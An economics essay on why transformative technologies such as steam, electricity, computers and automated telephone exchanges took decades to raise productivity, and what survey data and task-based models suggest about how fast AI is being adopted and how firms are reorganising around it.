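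Steam was slow to raise productivity because early engines burned too much coal. Watt's low-pressure engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal for work that a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century did with five. Cornish tin mines used high-pressure engines early in the century because coal was very expensive there, but the engines were not profitable in textile mills until after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Until then, a water wheel remained the sensible choice for most owners. Once steam was cheap, a mill owner could connect an engine to the existing shafts. Devine points out that the change from water to steam needed nothing like the redesign of factories that came with electricity.

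Steam supports the claim that a major technology can take many decades to matter, but it is poor evidence that reorganising work causes the delay. The boiler can count as a complement or as part of the engine, much like the transistor in the early computer. Railways, which also ran on steam, grew much faster. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the capital in British railways equalled 30% of annual GDP. Their largest contribution to growth came fairly quickly, although they needed tracks, bridges and signals that nobody had built before.

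### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David responded to this puzzle by comparing computers with electric power. He pointed out that Edison's electric lamp and first power stations were about as old in 1900 as Intel's first memory chip and microprocessor were in 1990. Only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1900. If computers followed the same course, their productivity gains were still to come.

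The productivity gains from computers seemed to arrive in the mid-1990s, just as economists were complaining that they were missing. In June 1996 the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston held the conference at which Rosenberg presented his paper on failed forecasts. The organisers, Fuhrer and Little, reported in *Technology and Growth* the common complaint that heavy investment in computers had had "disappointingly little impact on the productivity numbers". In a Cato Institute book chapter, Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Jon Samuels date the slump in US productivity growth from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s and describe a revival after it, led by the internet.

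The revival lasted only about a decade, and growth has generally been slow since the mid-2000s. Economists also disagreed about how much of the revival came from using computers and how much from rapid progress at the firms that made them. Gains in making computers don't depend on reorganising offices, so they would not support David's explanation.

Studies of individual organisations give better evidence about complements. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb review several in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*. Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that firms waited several years for information technology to make them more productive, and attributed the delay to the difficulty of developing new processes. David Dranove and colleagues followed American hospitals that bought electronic medical records. Hospitals in cities with many health-computing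 specialists eventually cut their costs, while those without a similar supply of specialists still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after adoption, though the technology was much the same. Hospitals chose whether and when to buy, so the comparison is not an experiment, but it isolates a complement more clearly than the history of factories does.

Crafts doubts that computers were slow to raise productivity. He cites estimates that information and communications technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever did in Britain. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which exaggerates the gap, but he puts the effect at a little less than 0.2 points. He suggests the real paradox is that people expected so much of computers. A technology can add steadily to growth while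 total growth is weak for other reasons, so weak total growth does not prove that the technology has no effect. Figures for total growth can also mislead because statisticians miss much of what firms spend on reorganising.

### Telephone exchanges

A factory owner had to wait for power companies, toolmakers and architects. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company for most of the twentieth century, made its own equipment and ran its own network, so it did not have to wait for other companies to act first. It still took decades to replace the operators who connected each call by hand. An inventor produced a mechanical switch in 1889. AT&T offered its first dial service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and it converted its last exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

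AT&T's operators connected calls, and its equipment, prices, accounts, billing and dealings with customers all assumed that a person would handle each call. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, found that AT&T knew the limits of manual switching in the 1900s and was already testing automatic equipment. But it could not gain from automating until it had adapted the machinery and the business to each other.

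That accounts for the slow start. The size of local markets helps explain why AT&T then took almost sixty years to finish. An exchange with n telephones has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, or about half a million for 1,000 telephones and about five billion for 100,000. Connecting calls by hand became much harder as an exchange grew, so machines paid off first in big cities. A few operators could handle a small rural exchange, so AT&T had little to gain from automating it until the equipment improved or the town grew.

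This delay was ninety years by the longest measure. According to the Cato Institute's *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, AT&T mechanised exchanges serving more than half of the US network between 1920 and 1940. Most of the change came within about twenty years of the first installation, and the other exchanges took another 38 years. Forecasters still underestimated how long this last stage would take. One warning at congressional hearings in 1940 was that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years".

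Feigenbaum and Gross argue that AT&T had reason to automate even though, as a regulated monopoly, it might seem to have had no need to hurry. Regulators capped the return it could earn on its capital, which might have weakened its interest in cutting costs. But they argue that this rule also rewarded AT&T for buying expensive machinery, since it could use the purchase to justify higher prices. With its profit margin limited, AT&T could also earn more only by carrying more calls, and the switchboards limited how many it could carry. Feigenbaum and Gross explain the incentive to automate well, but they say less about what a rival with dial telephones might have forced AT&T to do.

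### Doubts about general-purpose technologies as history

Economists often explain the long delays by calling steam, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies. Some historians object to the concept, and the economic historian Alexander Field doubts that it explains growth at all.

The category of general-purpose technologies has grown very large. Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of 16 examples that begins with the domestication of plants and includes writing, the three-masted sailing ship, the factory system, lean production (a Japanese method of running car plants) and the internet. David and Wright, who use the concept, worry that it "may be getting out of hand", because history may not be long enough for so many separate revolutions. A category this broad is little help in forecasting timing. Historians also mostly apply the label after a technology has spread and prompted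 other inventions, so it partly reflects the technology's success.

Historians can test the theory's prediction that growth should slow if one such technology runs its course before the next is ready. Economists had pointed to a slowdown in late nineteenth-century Britain, after steam and before electricity, but Crafts notes that statistical tests find at most a slight weakening of the growth trend in those years. The American surge of the 1920s fits the theory better, but it also required a change in the labour market.

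Another difficulty is that electricity, steam and computers, like Rosenberg's examples, are all successes, so we cannot learn from them how many promising technologies needed complements and never succeeded. These cases also leave out technologies that spread quickly. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid seed corn, which American farmers adopted fast where it suited local conditions, and vaccines and antibiotics, which had large effects on health in the mid-twentieth century without much change in how doctors worked. Penicillin still needed factories and a supply chain, but a doctor who already gave injections could use it at once.

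Penicillin and the electric motor differ partly in how many other tasks each one disrupts, and uses of a single technology can differ in the same way. Agrawal and colleagues describe a survey of 86,879 American workplaces in 2000. Businesses outside the big cities were, if anything, quicker to adopt e-mail and web browsing, which needed little expertise and were most valuable to people far from their customers and suppliers. Complicated internal systems, which firms had to fit to their own processes, were more common in large cities, where skilled help was easier to find. Similarly, a bank can add AI to its existing fraud checks and change little else, while other uses of AI need a new way of running the business.

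## How long adoption has taken, and whether AI is faster

American businesses adopted e-mail quickly but complicated internal systems slowly, so any single figure for how long adoption takes depends on what counts as adoption. One widely cited average, from the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, is 45 years. Yet according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, 61% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in August 2026, less than four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The two figures measure different things, and much of the disagreement about whether AI is spreading unusually fast comes from that difference.

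### How economists measure an adoption lag

The simplest way to measure adoption is to count users. The share of farmers who plant a new seed, or of households with a telephone, usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then faster, then levelling off. The lag is the time from the invention to a chosen point on the curve. But this method counts a household that makes one call a year the same as one that makes ten a day, and in many countries nobody recorded when the first users appeared.

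*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) instead works from how much each technology was used, with data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It relies on a regularity visible in a graph from *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption*, by Comin and Martí Mestieri. The graph plots landline calls, relative to the size of the economy, for the United States, Australia, Japan, Malawi, Pakistan and Burkina Faso. The six lines look roughly like copies of one curve, shifted right for countries that got telephones late and down for countries whose people make few calls for the size of their economy.

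To turn the sideways shift into a number of years, Comin and Hobijn built a model in which better versions of a technology keep appearing and a country adopts each one after the same delay, D. Leaving out the terms for the size and productivity of the economy, the model gives

ln(use) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − v − D)

where t is the year, v is the year of invention, and a, b and c are constants. The quantity t − v − D is the number of years since the technology arrived in the country. Its logarithm rises by 0.69 between the tenth year and the twentieth, but by only 0.22 between the fortieth and the fiftieth. A curve that still bends sharply therefore belongs to a country where the technology arrived recently, and the researchers can estimate the date of arrival even if the records begin years later. Changing a moves the whole curve up or down without altering its bend.

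Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, though the lag varied widely across technologies and countries. Their October 2008 draft put the average at 47 years, so some writers quote that figure. Countries adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention than older ones. Part of that acceleration could be an artefact, because nobody can observe a 45-year lag for a technology invented 20 years before the data end, and countries that have yet to adopt it have no lag to include.

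Other evidence suggests that most of the acceleration is real. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* measured how quickly lagging countries caught up with the leaders in using a technology. The gap closed by about 4% a year on average, which halves it in 17 years. Countries converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. In a separate study, Comin and Hobijn traced a country's speed of adoption mainly to its people's skills, its type of government, its openness to trade and whether it had already adopted the technology's predecessors. They attributed the faster spread since the Second World War to countries becoming more alike in these respects.

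A technology can arrive early and still be little used. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) separates arrival from use by estimating the sideways and vertical shifts in adoption curves together, using data on 25 major technologies in 139 countries. Over two centuries, poor countries came to receive new technologies almost as soon as rich ones, but they fell further behind in how much they used them. Comin and Mestieri explain the lower use by barriers to adoption and by distortions that steer resources to the wrong firms. Their results are for whole countries, but the same distinction applies to AI inside a single country or firm.

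### How many Americans use AI

In the tracker's August 2026 figures, 40.5% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. They spent 5.3% of all workers' hours using it and estimated that it saved time equal to 2.1% of all workers' hours. In a 40-hour week, the time saved is about 50 minutes per worker, or about two hours per user.

These figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64, and they fluctuate. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*, reported that in May 45.2% of workers had used generative AI and that it took up 6.3% of working hours. By August the share had fallen back to about its November 2025 level of 40.7%. The drop could be seasonal or due to chance differences between samples, and a single reading cannot show that use has stopped growing. It would also be unwise to extrapolate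 from the rise between November and May.

The US Census Bureau asks firms about their AI use in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 1.2 million businesses in rotation. The AI question begins "In the last two weeks, did this business use", and the rest of its wording has changed twice since the Bureau added it in September 2023.

| Two-week periods | What the Bureau asked about | Share of firms answering yes |
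|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to October 2025 | AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7%, rising to about 10% |
| November 2025 to 4 October 2026 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% |
| From 5 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that it was formerly called AI | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) gives the figures for the first wording. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Bureau's releases, gives those for the other two. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the Bureau made the last change to comply with an executive order. The new version also has a longer list of examples, including marketing, coding and customer service, which might prompt a few more firms to answer yes, but so far the rate has barely moved.

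The first change had a much larger effect. If the two series are joined, the share of firms using AI appears to nearly double within weeks, but most of the jump came from firms that used AI in marketing or administration and could now report it.

Other surveys give far higher figures for the same economy. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compared three surveys' estimates for the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. The Real-Time Population Survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs. The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives implied that 78% of the workforce worked at firms that used AI.

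Much of the spread comes from what each survey counts. If nine firms have 10 employees each and no AI, and one firm has 210 employees, a third of whom use AI, then 10% of the firms use AI, 70% of the workers are at a firm that uses it, and 23% of the workers use it themselves. Similarly, 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers, and the largest firms are the most likely to use AI. Willison calculated that about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees were using it by October 2026, compared with 21% of those with five to nine. Allen also suspects that executives now feel some pressure to say they use AI, which would raise the 78% figure.

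Question wording also affects comparisons between countries. The main European survey lists eight kinds of AI and asks firms whether they use any of them for any purpose. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), production accounts for only about 21% of the uses European firms report. On average, the share of European firms that use AI for any purpose is five times the share that use it in production. The paper applied the European pattern to the old US figures and predicted that 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose in early 2025, and 45% by October. The Census Bureau broadened its question a few weeks later and found 17%.

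The researchers conclude that the gap between workers and firms in the American data was "mostly illusory", but the new wording closed only about a fifth of the distance between the old figure and their prediction. They attribute some of the rest to the European list of named technologies, which may remind firms of uses they would otherwise forget. Firm size probably explains more of the gap between workers and firms than wording does. In the winter of 2025–26, the 18% of firms that used AI employed 32% of workers, which is much closer to the 41% of workers who said they used it.

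Firms have predicted their own AI adoption well in the short run. Allen notes that at the start of 2025 about 9% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and roughly 9% were using it by June. The following winter, firms expected a rate of about 22% six months later. In July 2026 the rate was between 21% and 22%.

### How deeply they use it

Far less AI is in use than these shares suggest. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) draws on supplementary questions that the Census Bureau asked businesses between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly one in ten of those approached, so firms with an interest in AI may be over-represented. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52%, followed by strategy and business development, at 45%.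 Production, distribution and sourcing, the functions in which a firm makes and moves physical goods, were among the least common.

In the same study, workers mostly used generative AI to write or edit, search for information and analyse documents. In about two-thirds of the firms where workers used it, they did so for three or fewer kinds of task. Two-thirds of AI-using firms said that AI only assisted people with their tasks and replaced none. Only about 2% of firms said that AI had reduced their employment, which is consistent with most firms having added it to existing jobs. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that firms using AI more broadly performed better commercially, but this may be because successful firms have more money and time to try new tools.

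Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call current use "widespread but shallow". They linked the Real-Time Population Survey to detailed occupations and tasks and found some use in almost all of them, but in most, fewer than half of workers used it. People doing nearly the same work differ widely in whether they use it, so the model's abilities cannot be the only limit. Some non-users may have good reasons, such as confidential data or an employer's ban, and others may never have tried it.

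The benefits are even more concentrated. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2026 survey of 38,375 adults in every state. In the survey, 45% of workers used AI for their job at least monthly, and 9% of workers said it saved them eight or more hours a week. That 9% accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. The time savings are workers' own estimates, and people are poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken. Even so, the pattern is roughly what we would expect if a small group had changed how they work and a large group occasionally asked AI for help with a letter.

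Executives report similar use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, the executives themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week with it. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Firms may predict quite accurately whether they will start using AI, but nobody yet knows whether they can predict how much they will gain from it.

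### The case for a slow impact

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, draws on this kind of evidence. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. New language models can appear every few months, while a hospital or a court may need years to work out how to use one safely. They expect transformative economic and social effects to take decades. They call this their median outcome but give no probability for it.

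Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the popular comparison with personal computers. By the tracker's figures, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time PCs needed. They object that a PC was an expensive purchase while a chatbot costs little or nothing to try, and that counting users ignores how many hours they spend. The objection to counting users is sound, and the hours give a less dramatic picture. In August 2024, the survey's researchers estimated that workers used generative AI for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Two years later the share was 5.3%, even though the models had improved enormously.

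*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their later summary, restates the argument that a long causal chain connects AI capability to impact. Benefits and harms come from using AI rather than from developing it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on what it can do are outside the system. This claim goes further than saying that adoption has been slow so far, because it implies that no improvement in the models could remove the delay by itself.

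By November 2026 the emphasis had changed a little. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and still argue that people and organisations will set the pace, but they give no number of years in their four theses. In medicine, for example, they note that people who expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease soon tend to forget clinical trials, which take years for safety and regulatory reasons. Critics often stop at that objection, but Kapoor and colleagues also want to ask whether drug testing could be made faster, for instance with computer simulations or different regulatory procedures. If it could, the lag would depend partly on policy, and a forecaster could not simply infer it from the past.

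*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, makes a sharper objection. It accepts that impacts may arrive gradually "at first", but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The logic is fair, because adoption can start slowly whether it stays slow or speeds up sharply later, and the surveys of 2025 and 2026 cannot distinguish the two cases. Slow adoption today is therefore weak evidence against a sharp acceleration, though the objection does not show that one will happen.

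### The case for speed

The better argument for speed is that AI avoids several of the delays that earlier technologies faced. It runs on networks and devices that people already have. To use electricity, a factory owner in 1900 needed motors, wiring and a power company, whereas an office worker needed only a web browser to start using ChatGPT. AI companies do need enormous data centres, but the same ones serve everybody, and a new customer does not have to wait for a wire to reach the building. If countries adopt a technology sooner when they already have the ones it builds on, as Comin and Hobijn found, then computers, smartphones and the internet should make AI's arrival unusually quick.

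Users can also give AI instructions in ordinary language, whereas earlier business software often required specialists. An employee can start using a chatbot without a specialist's help, or even without a decision by the firm. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI in some firms that had not formally adopted it. Using it well also requires recognizing which jobs to hand over and checking the answers, and the small group with large time savings suggests that this skill is unevenly spread.

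AI also improves without users having to buy new equipment. A factory had to buy a better electric motor to benefit from it, but an AI company's customers can use a better model the day it is released, in the same product. A worker who began by asking for help with e-mails can later hand over a whole report, without anyone having to decide again to adopt AI. This would let depth of use grow much faster than it did for electricity, though mainly for work done on a computer, because a better model does not provide a warehouse with robots.

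The share of working hours spent using AI may miss some of this growth. Someone might spend ten minutes giving an AI agent a day's work and checking the result, so as agents take on longer tasks, use could deepen while the hours stay flat. Time saved is a better measure, although workers have to guess how long the work would have taken them without AI, and some of the new output would be work they would never have attempted. By this measure, too, use did not deepen over the summer of 2026. Workers estimated that AI saved them 2.2% of working hours in May and 2.1% in August.

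The Census figures are the best recent evidence that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies. While the wording of the survey question stayed the same, the share of firms using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points in about 46 weeks. At that rate, half of all firms would use AI by late 2029, seven years after ChatGPT's release. Adoption rarely follows a straight line, so this estimate could easily be off by several years in either direction. But reaching half of American firms within a decade would be very fast by historical standards, even if most of those firms used AI lightly.

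### What goes wrong when 45 years is the base rate

Comin and Hobijn's 45-year average, drawn from many countries and technologies, could serve as a base rate for AI. The 45 years run from a technology's invention, so adding them to today's date would be a mistake. But AI has no obvious invention date. Researchers founded the field under that name in 1956, Google's researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Adding 45 years gives 2001, 2062 or 2067, and nothing in the method favours any of these dates.

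The 45-year average also measures the delay before a technology is first used in a typical country, counting poor countries and nineteenth-century inventions equally with the rest. AI is already in use in the United States and most of the world, so using the average to predict that AI will need until the 2060s confuses the delay before first use with the delay before impact. Any base rate for first use should give more weight to recent inventions. For software available on a phone, the delay is a few years at most.

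AI's quick arrival doesn't mean its impact will be quick too. Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries now receive technologies soon after rich ones but still use them much less. The time AI has saved is mostly the time needed to build networks, ship equipment and teach people a specialised way of giving instructions. Firms still need time to find good uses, redesign jobs and procedures, and win the trust of customers and regulators. AI might shorten some of that as well, if it can help firms reorganise.

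American factories' switch to electric motors is a closer comparison than the 45-year average for how long firms will take to use AI extensively. The main part of that switch took about thirty years, including time to build power stations and buy motors. Most AI users can skip such steps, so a forecaster has reason to expect office work to take less than thirty years. How much less is hard to say, because neither the factory statistics nor Comin and Hobijn's data separate the years spent waiting for equipment from the years spent learning to use it.

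## Why firms must reorganise first, and why the gains are hard to see

Learning to use AI well often means changing several jobs and procedures at once. Recent economic models explain why a firm may gain little from giving AI one task but a great deal from giving it several. Economists also have an explanation for why the cost of these changes appears in official statistics before the benefit.

### When tasks depend on one another

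To forecast AI's effect on jobs, researchers usually start by judging which of an occupation's tasks a language model could speed up. They call the share of such tasks the occupation's exposure. Adding up tasks like this makes sense if each one contributes to output separately. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, analyse jobs in which the tasks depend on one another. They build on a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this theory the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the product however well people do the rest.

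Suppose a consultant has six hours to produce a report, which involves gathering data, analysing it and advising the client. The report is worth $1,000 multiplied by the quality of each task, scored from 0 to 1. Spending two hours on a task gives a quality of 0.5, three hours gives 0.6 and six hours gives 0.9. If the consultant does all three tasks, spending two hours on each, the report is worth 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = $125.

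Suppose an AI tool can gather the data or analyse it, each at quality q, but cannot advise the client. Each task it takes over costs the firm $120 per report in software, set-up and supervision. If the firm automates one task, the consultant has three hours for each of the others and the report is worth 1,000 × q × 0.6 × 0.6, or 360q. If the firm automates both, the consultant spends all six hours on the client and the report is worth 900q². After paying for the tools, the firm has the following left.

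| Quality of the AI (q) | No task automated | One task automated | Two tasks automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | $125 | $78 | $32 |
| 0.60 | $125 | $96 | $84 |
| 0.65 | $125 | $114 | $140 |
| 0.70 | $125 | $132 | $201 |

An AI of quality 0.55 already does better than the consultant does in two hours, but the firm is better off without it. At a quality of about 0.64, the firm's best choice changes from no tools to both, and the value of the report before the cost of the tools nearly triples, from $125 to $365. Automating only one task is never the best choice, whatever the AI's quality. With an AI of quality 0.65, automating one task adds $109 to the report's value, which is less than the tool's $120 cost, but automating the other as well adds a further $146. A forecaster who tracked this firm's use of AI would have seen no change through years of steady improvement, until quality reached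 about 0.64.

The jump depends on the $120 set-up cost. If the tools were free, the firm would automate one task when the AI's quality passed 0.35 and the other when it passed 0.40. Set-up costs are small for a chatbot in a browser and large for a system that needs new procedures, so the model applies better to such systems than to occasional help with a letter.

Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another. In the example, automation raises the consultant's quality at advising the client from 0.5 to 0.9, which makes the advising more valuable and could raise pay. Gans is more guarded in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for a general audience. If AI takes over 90% of a lawyer's work, clients may buy more and better legal advice, or the same amount from fewer lawyers. If AI could credibly take over the remaining 10% too, the effect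 on pay would become harder to predict.

*Workflows and Automation* (Trammell, 2026) derives a similar pattern from a different assumption, that people learn things from one task that make them better at another. For example, a consultant who has gathered the data might give better advice. Automating the first few tasks in such a cluster adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks then adds more.

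### Steps that sit next to each other

In most work one step feeds the next, and someone has to check what an AI has done before passing it on. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, built a model around that checking. Let t be the time a worker needs to instruct the AI on a step and check the result, and q the chance that the AI gets it right. The worker repeats the request until it succeeds, so the step takes t/q on average. If the AI does several steps in a row, which they call a chain, the worker checks only the last one, and the average time is

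t(last step) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Each extra step makes the whole run less likely to succeed but adds no further checking.

They give an example with three steps that take a person 25, 6 and 8 minutes, if we read their units of time as minutes. The AI succeeds at these steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and the person needs 25, 3.5 and 4 minutes to instruct it and check the result of each attempt. If each step is judged separately, the person should do the first two and the AI the last, for an average total of 35.4 minutes. But if the AI does all three in a chain, the person checks only the final result, and the work takes an average of 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. The AI ends up doing the middle step, even though it usually fails at it and the person would be faster, because stopping for the person to do it would mean another check.

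The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, two steps suit AI fairly well and two suit it badly. If the two kinds alternate, the firm does best without AI, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are adjacent, the AI does both and the total falls to about 24 minutes. A count of exposed tasks would be the same for both workflows.

Better AI then saves time unevenly. Demirer and colleagues model a workflow with one hard and one easy step, and raise the AI's quality from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 14 minutes. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the AI does only the easy step and the work takes a little over 10 minutes. Above 0.92, the AI does both steps, and the time falls to 4 minutes as quality approaches 1. More than half of the total saving comes from the last 8% of the improvement.

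The model assumes that checking the final result catches earlier mistakes. That is reasonable for a program that either passes its tests or fails. But a wrong figure from the first step can go unnoticed in a well-written report, and a worker who knows this will check the steps in between, which removes much of the saving.

To test the model, the researchers needed to know which steps people give to AI and the order of the steps. One dataset covers 872 American occupations from O*NET, a government database of job tasks. In 2025 Anthropic matched millions of conversations with Claude to these tasks, and by that measure 13% of them are done with AI. O*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers asked a language model to arrange them. The other dataset covers 525 business processes, such as procurement, whose steps practitioners had written down in order. The researchers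 took the AI labels for these steps from the most similar O*NET tasks, and only 4% of steps received one.

In both datasets, steps done with AI come in longer runs than chance would produce. The average run was 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Among similar tasks in different occupations, a task was four to six percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task just before or after it did. Tasks two places away made no clear difference. In the business processes, people also used AI less where the suitable steps were more scattered. The occupations show no clear effect of this kind, although a February 2026 version of the paper reported one.

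These results are correlations. Runs of 1.45 steps mean that most AI use in 2025 was one step at a time. The data come from people talking to a chatbot, so they are weak evidence about the agents that now carry out long tasks by themselves. None of the tests covers sudden jumps, the prediction that matters most to a forecaster.

Over a longer period, a firm can also change which tasks each job includes. A university pays a professor the full rate for wiping the board because bringing in someone cheaper in the middle of a lecture would take more time than it saved. AI removes skilled steps from a job, which makes it cheaper for one person to cover more of the work, but it may also make it easier to pass work between people. Demirer and colleagues therefore make no prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

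### How reorganising lowers measured productivity

A firm has to pay for the redesign before it gains from it, and national statisticians count most of that spending as an ordinary cost of production. When a firm buys a machine, they record an investment. When its staff spend a month learning a new system or rewriting procedures, the statisticians record a month of work and no output from it, although the firm has acquired what economists call an intangible asset, which will last for years. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, work out how this omission affects productivity figures.

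Suppose a firm has 100 workers, who each make $100,000 worth of goods a year, and no other inputs. Ten of them spend the first two years redesigning the work around AI, then return to making goods. If the redesign succeeds, every worker makes 15% more from the third year on. If it fails, they make as much as before.

| | Measured productivity if the redesign succeeds | Corrected productivity if it succeeds | Measured productivity if it fails |
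|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Year 3 onwards | 115 | about 110 | 100 |

In each of the first two years the firm produces $9 million of goods and $1 million of new procedures, but the statistics include only the goods. From the third year, the statistics attribute to the workers gains that come partly from the $2 million of procedures the firm has built up. The corrected productivity figure is lower because it counts the use of those procedures as an input, here at $500,000 a year. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, first dipping and then overshooting.

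For a whole economy the correction is roughly

true growth = measured growth + s(U) × g(U) − s(N) × g(N)

where g(U) is the growth of spending on intangibles, s(U) is that spending as a share of output, g(N) is the growth of the accumulated stock of intangibles and s(N) is the share of income the stock earns. Early in the life of a technology, firms increase this spending quickly and have little stock, so the plus term is larger and official growth is too low. Later the spending levels off while the stock goes on growing and earning, and official growth is too high.

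Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to American data on computer hardware and software, and found that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures implied. This gap in the level of productivity built up over decades. Spread evenly over thirty years, it would have added about half a percentage point to growth each year, which is large compared with the growth rates of the period but far short of an industrial revolution. The estimate depends on the value of intangible assets, which they infer from share prices. If investors value a technology company highly because it has few competitors, or because they are too optimistic, the method will overstate its intangibles.

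### What studies of firms and workers have found

A dip in productivity can also be real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, together with performance records for the same businesses. The data predate ChatGPT, so the AI was mostly software that makes predictions, such as programs that find faulty products in photographs. Factories that used more AI were at first less productive. One standard deviation more AI use went with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after allowing for many other differences between factories.

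A second method, meant to separate cause from correlation, gave a loss of about 44%. That estimate applies only to factories whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had staff with the right skills, and McElheran and colleagues warn against applying it to well-prepared firms. A loss that large is hard to believe even for badly prepared ones.

Early adopters that survived grew faster later. Greater AI use was associated with about 0.8% growth in employment over four years, while manufacturing as a whole lost 1.5% of its jobs. It was also associated with about 2% higher productivity growth at younger factories. Older factories had most of the losses. About half of their losses came from abandoning management practices that had worked well, such as systematic monitoring of production.

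Their factories also accumulated half-finished goods, bought robots and shed workers while they adjusted. This is direct evidence of disruption, which is separate from the accounting explanation. The firm's losses in the first two years of the table appear only in the statistics, but these factories did produce less for a time. A forecaster who corrected the official figures for hidden investment would still have to subtract such losses.

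The best data on generative AI and jobs come from Denmark, where the state keeps monthly records of every employee's pay, hours and occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked these records to a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They chose 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared.

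Employers' efforts greatly affected how much workers used chatbots. Where the employer encouraged chatbots, provided one and trained staff, 28% of workers used them daily and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Where employers did none of this, 7% used them daily. New kinds of work also appeared, such as reviewing what the AI had written and drafting rules for its use.

Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots' average effect on pay and recorded hours was close to zero, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects above 2%. This held for daily users, people who reported large time savings and workplaces that had invested in chatbots. Users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to affect the average.

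Researchers had found that employment of early-career workers was falling in the American occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in Denmark, but it was no worse at workplaces that had adopted chatbots, so something other than chatbots probably caused it there.

They interpret these results as the early part of a J-curve, but the data can also be explained without one. In the first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the average user saved only 3% of working time, and little of that reached pay. Savings of that size would barely affect wages whether or not a larger gain was coming. Most users also put the time they saved into other tasks, so we would not expect their hours to fall. The Danish records of firms' finances stopped in 2022, so the study could not measure whether workplaces with chatbots produced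 more. All of this evidence concerns the chatbots of 2024, which could do much less than today's models.

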